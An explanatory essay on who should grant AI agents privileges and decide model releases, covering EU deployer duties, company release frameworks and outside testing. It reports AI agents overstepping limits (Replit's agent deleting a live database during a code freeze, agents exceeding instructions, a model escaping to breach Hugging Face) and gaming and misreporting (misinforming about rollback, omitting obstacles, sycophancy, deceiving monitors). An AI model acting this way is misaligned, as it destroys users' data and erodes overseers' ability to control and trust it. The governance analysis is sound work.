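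Judging actions one at a time also misses their combined effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user forbade. An employee might let the assistant copy files to a shared folder in the morning, then let it make the folder public in the afternoon. The paper proposes an approval screen that restates what the user wanted and describes what the new action and the earlier ones would do together.

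### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told him a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one and wrote that it worked, in a post reproduced by LatestLY.

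Lemkin had given the agent permission to build and change his app. According to SaaStr's own account, this also let the agent destroy live business data, because the development and live versions of the app shared one database. SaaStr had never imagined that they would, so Lemkin hadn't knowingly granted this power. He then tried to revoke it by repeatedly telling the agent to stop making changes, including eleven warnings in capital letters, but no software enforced the instruction.

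The agent later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since models' accounts of their own misconduct are often inaccurate.

Using a separate development database by default would have prevented the deletion, whatever caused it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible, and the company began introducing this separation within days. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, which builds least privilege into the product. Replit also added a planning-only mode, but it helps only users who think to switch it on.

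A second default, an undo function that doesn't depend on the agent, would have limited the harm. Replit already had a rollback function, and The Stack quotes Replit's documentation on it, but Lemkin asked Replit's agent, which gave him wrong information about the product.

Replit seems to bear most of the responsibility, because it chose the shared database and was best placed to know the danger. Lemkin could have kept his own backup, or kept real data out of the app while an agent was still changing it. But Replit sells its service to people who aren't programmers, who can't be expected to ask how many databases there are.

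### Who can judge what

Only the developer can know how the model behaved in tests without safeguards, how often it has overstepped across all customers, and what changed in the latest version. A customer with 50 employees may never see a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, while the developer may see it a hundred times a day. The developer should therefore tell customers which kinds of failure it has seen and what privileges the model had when they happened, and warn them before it replaces the model behind a running agent.

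Only the deployer can know what its own systems hold. It knows, or can find out, which password opens the payroll, which clients have forbidden it to share their data, whether the backups work, and how tired its staff are by late afternoon. It can test its approval process by planting harmful requests, as Anthropic did, and it can name a person responsible for each agent. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations give up control gradually as they delegate, and that agents keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They want a named person to be responsible for every standing instruction. The paper is an opinion piece, but the suggestion takes little effort to follow, and an agent with valid passwords and no owner is easy to overlook.

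Companies such as Replit, which turn a model into a product, decide which privileges come with the product and which ones a customer has to switch on.

Private users can reasonably judge whether to spend $12 on travel insurance, whether they would miss a file, and who should see a photograph. They can't judge whether a command is dangerous or how a model will behave over a thousand sessions, so if a product asks them to approve a line of code, their click isn't an informed decision. Products for private users should instead ask about consequences in ordinary words, and start with a spending limit, an undo function and no access to anything the user hasn't chosen.

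### People who never agreed

A user can accept a risk to their own files and money, but not on behalf of other people, who know nothing about the agent and have no chance to refuse. In Yan's simulation, 101 participants received a request to let the agent read private messages, and 48 approved it. Private messages also contain what other people wrote in confidence, and nobody had asked those people for permission.

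The same applies to anyone who receives the agent's emails, uses the code it writes or appears in the files it reads. An approval screen shows only that the user agrees. For actions that affect outsiders, a firm needs rules that an employee can't override by clicking "approve", such as a ban on sending client data to a new address.

Firms may have too little reason to set such rules because, like developers, they bear only part of the harm. Suppose that letting an assistant run unattended saves a firm €50,000 a year but adds a 1% chance each year of a data leak that would do €20 million of harm. The expected harm is €200,000 a year, so the firm gains by granting the privilege if it would bear less than a quarter of that harm. Liability law can remove this gain by making the firm pay for more of the harm.

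### Deployers' duties and liability in Europe

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work. Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure whether the people overseeing the system catch problems.

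These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules.

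Many agents will stay outside Article 26 even then, because an assistant that handles ordinary email and code isn't a high-risk system. It could become one if the firm used it to sort job applications. The Act also has a wider rule on AI literacy, under which staff should understand the systems they use. A&O Shearman (2026) describes the revised version as an obligation of means, so an organisation must make an effort but needn't guarantee a result. Data protection law already applies whenever an agent reads personal data.

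The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, deals with compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have to pass their own laws to carry it out. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The harm covered is death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work.

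A deployer is usually not the manufacturer, but it can legally become one if it substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. Choosing among settings the developer provides probably doesn't count as substantial modification, but retraining the model might. If a defect and a deployer's careless grant of access together harm a private person, that person can still claim full compensation from the manufacturer. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear warning.

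Claims against the deployer mostly depend on its contracts and on national negligence law. The injured person generally has to show that the deployer was careless, so records of who granted which privilege, and on what evidence, would matter a great deal.

The directive wouldn't help a company in SaaStr's position, because only individuals can claim under it and it excludes data used for work. A business that loses its database has to rely on its contract with the supplier and on national law, so it should settle who pays for such a loss before it gives an agent standing credentials.

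## How developers make the release decision

Customers can only choose among systems that a developer has decided to release. A few senior people at each company make that decision, mostly from reports written by their own staff.

### From test results to a signature

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model may have reached a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work against each, and how much risk remains. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards.

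The group only advises. OpenAI states that its leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, or decide without the group, so the group can't hold up a release by withholding its view. In the framework, OpenAI also asks the group to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The table compares four companies. The columns for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based on policies from early 2025. Both companies have since revised their policies, so some details may have changed.

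| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 |
| **Who writes the assessment** | Staff, in two reports | Staff, in two reports | Staff, as a safety case for each threshold reached | Staff under the Director of Alignment and Risk |
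| **Who reviews it** | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, sometimes outside ones | A corporate governance body, such as the AGI Safety Council | Research or product teams and, as needed, reviewers from several fields |
| **Who decides** | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same governance body | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
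| **Who can overrule** | The board | The policy names nobody, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hear of the decision before release | The policy names nobody | The policy names nobody, but the board has general oversight |
| **What the company publishes** | System card | System card, and since 2026 regular risk reports | Model card and safety report | Preparedness report |

Meta's framework is unclear about who must approve a deployment. One passage allows either the Chief AI Officer or the director responsible for the risk assessment to approve it, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. Under the first passage, the director could both carry out the risk assessment and approve the release.

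Stelling and colleagues found that the twelve frameworks they scored often leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies also scored 0% on internal audit, in which employees outside the responsible team check whether it follows the rules. A company may have these arrangements without writing them down, but then outsiders can't hold the company to them.

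OpenAI has a second document for its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026. It counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Outsiders could use a list of those conditions to judge when OpenAI should reconsider a release, but the document doesn't clearly commit OpenAI to publishing it.

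### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had meanwhile required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

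In the old framework, OpenAI said that it would halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework. It described the safeguards in the same announcement and began the release two days later. The safeguards may have been good, but outsiders learned what OpenAI required for a Critical model only when it was about to release one.

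On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new practices as still in progress, and the company does not appear to have published it by early December. In a November blog post, OpenAI wrote that every model now needs a safety review before it advances to the next stage, and that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework had required the group's review for every release it covered. OpenAI may have worded the post loosely, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group has lost influence until the company publishes the new rules.

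OpenAI did revise its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the revised version puts faithfulness to human intent first, and OpenAI concedes that current models don't yet fully meet it. Testers can measure a model against the Model Spec, but it doesn't determine who approves a release.

### The update that flattered users

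On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) how it had decided to release a model update. The update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

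The good results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by whether users liked it. A model that learns to please people will do well on both measures, whether or not it serves them well. The testers' unease was vague, but it wasn't based on user approval.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when it can't measure the problem precisely. This is right but hard to apply, because an expert will find something slightly off in almost any new model. A company could ask the testers who object to show the behaviour in, say, 20 conversations, and delay the release until somebody has counted how often it occurs. In this case, a delay of a few days would probably have been enough.

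The Safety Advisory Group's procedure was not designed to catch flattery, because the Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Most release decisions concern lesser harms like this, so a company also needs someone with the authority to delay a release for ordinary faults.

### The model that stayed inside

OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model had failed on scope and on how it reported its work. The company's own researchers raised these concerns, according to Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

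In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", by which Jain means giving up when a task runs into friction. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

The two goals conflict if an agent can't tell permitted workarounds from forbidden ones. Suppose it runs into an obstacle in 100 tasks. In 90, there is a permitted way round it, such as using a second copy of a missing file. In the other 10, the only way round is forbidden, such as using a colleague's password. Making the agent more persistent would help it complete more of the 90 tasks, but would also lead it to break the rules in more of the other 10.

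| How the agent responds to an obstacle | Tasks it finishes properly | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Presses on half the time | 45 | 5 |
| Always presses on | 90 | 10 |
| Presses on, but recognises nine of the ten forbidden routes and stops | 90 | 1 |

In the first three rows, violations increase with persistence. The last row shows that a developer can avoid this trade-off by teaching the agent which obstacles are prohibitions. A model rewarded only for finishing its tasks learns the behavior in the third row.

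Customer complaints probably push developers the same way. Customers notice immediately when an agent leaves a task unfinished, but they may never learn that it used someone's password, especially if it omits this from its report. GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults were therefore worse in combination.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined staying "within scope and authorisation". Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but added that the released information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. OpenAI gave neither a failure rate nor a figure for the threshold the model had missed. Developers usually publish such results in a system card,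 but they don't normally produce one for a model they never release.

It is hard to say how OpenAI would decide under less pressure. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after its agents exceeded their instructions on government websites, and the heads of AI companies were to meet President Trump the next day. A release that went wrong would have been unusually embarrassing. But withholding a finished model is expensive, and OpenAI could have released it with a warning.

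The missing figures became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz quotes it, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. Jain's complaint about GPT-6.1 had also partly concerned its reporting. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse, or perhaps OpenAI changed its standard for release. OpenAI could show which by publishing results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests.

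A company that tries one version after another can also get a model through its own review by luck. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing, and the company submits ten such versions, none better than the last. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. There is no sign that this happened with GPT-6.2, but a reader who sees only the version that passed can't rule it out. Developers should therefore report in the system card how many earlier candidates failed, and why.

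### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

The developer knows more about a new model than anyone else. Its staff have seen the model without safeguards, read its transcripts and watched it change during training. They can often tell whether a strange result comes from the model or from a broken test.

A developer can act quickly. OpenAI halted training and testing of its strongest models for 11 days after a configuration error gave one of its models limited internet access on 20 September, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. An outside body would normally need longer just to learn what had happened.

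Leaving the decision to the developer also keeps one party responsible for it. If an outside body approved each release, a developer could point to the approval when something went wrong, even if the developer had known more about the danger than that body did.

However, developers don't always understand the information they have. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic between agents in May 2026 but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. This doesn't show that an outsider would have done better, because nobody outside the company could have seen the traffic at all.

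People also tend to think well of their own work. A team that has spent months on a model has seen it succeed thousands of times, and is inclined to treat a failure as an exception. OpenAI made this kind of mistake when it underestimated how capable the model that escaped was, and so failed to monitor it.

### Revenue, rivals and investors

A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and others bear part of the harm if it releases too early. Competition adds to the pressure to release. In 2025, OpenAI changed its policy so that it can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must disclose any such adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the change. The conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards in response to a rival, but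 OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Investors have already paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. As an illustration, spreading that evenly over ten years would come to about $1 billion a week. If Anthropic delayed a release, it could use the computers for other work, but it would still have to pay for them.

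Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 added shareholders who can sell within minutes of hearing that a model will be late. Executives and employees who hold shares would also lose money if the price fell. But a listed company must tell investors about serious risks, and a disaster would hurt the share price far more than a delay. The listing did not prevent Anthropic from making a costly decision on 30 November, when it announced its pause in general releases, though we can't tell from one case what it would do after a few poor quarters.

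Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety, according to the Axios report of 24 November, which relied on unnamed sources and was relayed by Daily Sabah. These employees also worry that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, and that the most advanced internal models give deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back releases even when this is costly. OpenAI replied that it has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

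These accounts are hard to weigh because readers can't check what the sources had seen, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. But two researchers have said similar things under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads a team that stress-tests alignment, said the company doesn't yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Their statements are good evidence that informed people disagree with their employers, though they don't show that any particular release was wrong.

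### A named owner and a "no" that holds

Several proposals would leave the decision with the developer but make objections harder to override. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each consequential decision to have an identifiable owner who can later be asked why they approved it. Before anyone acts on the decision, a written record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, how the owner answered the objections, and whether the company could still reverse the decision.

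Current policies only partly establish who is responsible for a release decision. Meta names two positions but doesn't make clear which of them decides. OpenAI's governance framework makes companies, such as OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for obeying the law, but only a person can explain what they were thinking when a release was approved.

A named owner may become too cautious, since people remember a disaster longer than a useful product that came out late. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose judging the owner by the record rather than the outcome. An owner who disclosed the uncertainty and answered every warning in writing would then have a defense even if the release went badly. They also want the record to cover earlier decisions, such as which incidents the company classed as minor, because these may determine whether the system is released long before anyone signs.

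A second proposal is that a single objection should be enough to stop a release. Before a rocket launch, the controllers are asked in turn whether to proceed, and any of them can stop the countdown without persuading the others. At OpenAI, by contrast, leadership can overrule the whole advisory group.

Suppose four people independently review a release. Each has a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one.

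| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 94% | 19% |
| At least three must object | 31% | 0.05% |

Letting any one reviewer stop a launch helps a great deal when the reviewers are mediocre. It also holds up nearly one safe release in five, which is acceptable if someone can resolve a mistaken objection in a few days. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because reviewers who read the same report tend to miss the same things, and some would hesitate to object if they knew that their objection alone would stop a launch.

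A company could limit this last problem by letting an objection block the release only until the objector withdrew it or a more senior person overruled it in writing and under their own name. A determined chief executive could still go ahead, but there would be a record of who overruled the objection.

Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the authority to stop a release is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI's 11-day halt to its own training is better evidence than any policy, although it doesn't show that a junior reviewer can stop a launch. The most informative number would be how many decisions changed after a challenge, which a company could publish without revealing anything about its models.

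### Testers, boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Testers can judge a model more freely if they don't report to the people who want to sell it. At NASA, a separate team with its own managers and budget checks software on which astronauts' lives depend. A developer can partly copy this by having the head of testing report to the board and by not tying testers' bonuses to launch dates. The testers would still work for a company that needs revenue, and many would own its shares. They also need the engineers' help to get the best out of a model, so they can't be entirely separate.

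Board committees are further from the product. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. This gives them a veto, whereas the advisory group can only make a recommendation. But the committee's members depend on management for most of their information, and if they first hear of a problem in the week of the launch, they have little time to understand it. The committee would be more useful if the head of testing could bring it an objection directly.

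Experience with bank supervision suggests that giving a regulator powers doesn't ensure it will use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Switzerland's financial regulator, which had broad powers and had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years, but did not use its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the board less dependent on investors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and a special class of shares lets them elect some of the directors at first and a majority later. The trustees don't approve releases. If Anthropic repeatedly released models too early, they could choose directors willing to replace the chief executive, but this would take far longer than a launch.

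Anthropic wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Investors need some protection against trustees who act unreasonably, but this power also lets them weaken the trust when they dislike what it does, which is when the trust is most useful. Whether the listing made such a change more likely depends on how many votes the new shares carry.

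### Employees who object

Employees are often the first to notice that a test was poor or that a manager ignored a result. At OpenAI, they may request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information. Seeing this evidence allows them to object to it. They can also report suspected violations of the framework, and OpenAI promises to investigate these reports.

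People who object to a release need protection from punishment as much as they need access. Rosenbacke and colleagues want them to have the same protection as workers on a Toyota assembly line, any of whom can pull a cord to stop production and may not be punished for it. The public would see only a summary of the record, showing who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An independent supervisor would see the full record, including the objector's name.

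Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of its framework confidentially or anonymously, and it promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. All reports will ultimately go to its internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director also approve releases, so an employee who believes they approved one wrongly would be complaining to the people responsible. Meta could avoid this by sending such complaints straight to its board.

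## What outside testers and auditors contribute

Unlike employees who object to a release, outside assessors usually don't depend on the company for their pay, but they rely on it for almost everything they see. How much they can contribute therefore depends on how much access, time and freedom to publish they get.

### Three jobs

Outside assessors can test the model, check whether the developer followed its own policy, or observe the company from inside. People often call all three auditing, though they are different jobs.

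| | Testing the model | Auditing the developer | Observing from inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | The model with and without its safeguards, ideally with the right to train it further | Internal reports, the test records behind them, and the staff who wrote them | An employee's accounts and contact with colleagues, over months |
| **What it can find** | A dangerous ability or a jailbreak that the developer missed | A skipped test, or a conclusion that the results don't support | An unreleased model, or a trend that no single test reveals |
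| **What it tends to miss** | Models the developer hasn't shared, and dangers that arise in use | A danger that the policy doesn't cover | Anything the company keeps off limits |

A tester needs deeper access than future users will have. If a specialist can't get an unfiltered model to plan an attack, a customer who also has to get past the filters probably can't either. If the specialist faces the same filters as the customer, a failed attempt is much weaker evidence, because a more patient customer might succeed. Before an open-weight release, the tester should also be able to retrain the model.

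Auditors can work from documents alone, but they then depend on what the documents include. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning solely from its internal risk report. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had left out a failed test.

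Testing and auditing sometimes overlap. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. This was a test, but it required access to the company's internal systems.

### Who tests models now

METR concentrates on how well models work by themselves and on AI that speeds up AI research. SecureBio tests knowledge of biology, and Apollo Research looks for deception. None of them has a right to access a model. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found no sign that METR had received special access after that, although many people in the field assumed it had standing access. Access has become more common, and METR's work in 2026 included a pre-release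 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

Two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, also test models before release. Both rely on developers' cooperation. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

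That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long the assessments took, what they found, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. It also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported some that the companies left out. But CAISI has only about $15 million this year, while AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff.

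### How long testers get

Developers often bring in outside testers shortly before launch. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. The table shows some of them, with the source of each figure.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About one week | METR's report |
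| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | Eight days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days | System card |

The compiler used an AI model to gather these figures and checked only some of them against the originals. The collection also leaves out every test whose length nobody disclosed, so the tests it includes may not be typical. The original documents can also disagree, as when OpenAI's system card for its models o3 and o4-mini gives the length of METR's work as 15 days and METR's report gives it as three weeks. Both would be right if OpenAI counted only working days.

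Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, or 15% of that. METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its release, which roughly matches the standard and seems to be the longest documented access to a recent model.

With so little time, testers mostly run the tests they already have. Suppose a team gets a model for five working days. The team might need one day to connect the model to its testing tools, two to run its standard tests, and two to read the transcripts and write the report. If the team finds something odd in a transcript on the fourth day, it has no time to design an experiment to explain it. If the developer fixes a fault, the team can't check the fix before the launch.

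Apollo Research received a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second on 26 January, less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo expected to need a lot of time to develop suitable experiments, and decided not to give a formal assessment. That decision was more useful to readers than a hurried "no problems found", but it meant the model was released without an assessment from Apollo.

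Short testing windows become a bigger problem as models work alone for longer. If a task takes a model two days, the team in the example can run it only twice in succession. The team could run 20 copies at once, but 20 runs without a failure would only put the failure rate below about 15% by the 3/n rule. Testers may also receive an earlier checkpoint than the one customers get.

A developer could ease these problems by giving testers regular access during training, so that they already have working tools and a list of open questions when they receive the final version. For a hosted model, testers could also continue after launch, as long as the developer agrees in advance how it will respond to a bad result.

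### When a tester doesn't get the model

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Britain's AISI would not get to test them. Kelly's source was Politico, which cited unnamed sources saying the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

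According to Kelly's article, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither company had answered questions for the article by the time it was published, and neither they nor AISI seem to have said publicly whether the institute received the models later. It is therefore unclear whether the companies refused AISI access or only delayed it.

For a test before release, the difference may not matter much. A developer that sets aside one week for outside testing can't easily fit in tests by two governments one after the other, so the second gets the model after the launch. AISI could then use it as an ordinary customer, but with the safeguards switched on and too late to influence the release.

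AISI could do nothing if a developer refused it access to a model, because no law entitles it to access. Developers also lose little by refusing, since the public often doesn't hear about it. Developers could change this by listing in each system card which testers had access, for how long and to which version, and which testers were turned down. Readers could then tell whether outside testers had found no problems or had never tested the model.

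### Employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. Embedded evaluators have nearly as much access as employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

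The first detailed terms came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of the models' architecture.

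Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes employee-level access as the highest of three tiers. At the lowest tier, organisations such as SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and may publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

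In his review of Amodei's essay of 30 November, Mowshowitz praises the original commitment but argues that it "has not entirely survived contact with reality". He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI do good by letting evaluators in, but don't give them full employee-like access because the companies have intellectual property to protect and the arrangement is expensive and annoying.

The exceptions Anthropic has published partly support his view. Customer data and legal advice matter little for most questions about a model's safety. Architecture can matter more, because a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would weaken the monitoring described in the section on behaviour. An evaluator who can't see the design would have to rely on the staff to mention it. But few employees of any company can see everything, and METR's access appears to go well beyond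 what outside testers had before. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published its terms in as much detail, so it is harder to say how far its arrangement falls short.

The team's small size is a more practical limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that supervisors place inside large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The METR team will have to choose what to examine, and it should publish what it left out.

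### What METR learned about the pace of development

METR's study of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, published on 5 November, shows what assessors can learn from internal data. The work began well before the September pledge and is separate from it, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

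METR's researchers worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they reviewed internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three of these, which finished training between July and October. A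 tester who receives each model a week before launch couldn't have made this estimate.

The estimate is rough. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. METR saw informal polls in which employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but it treated these as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

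The study also let METR act as an auditor. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

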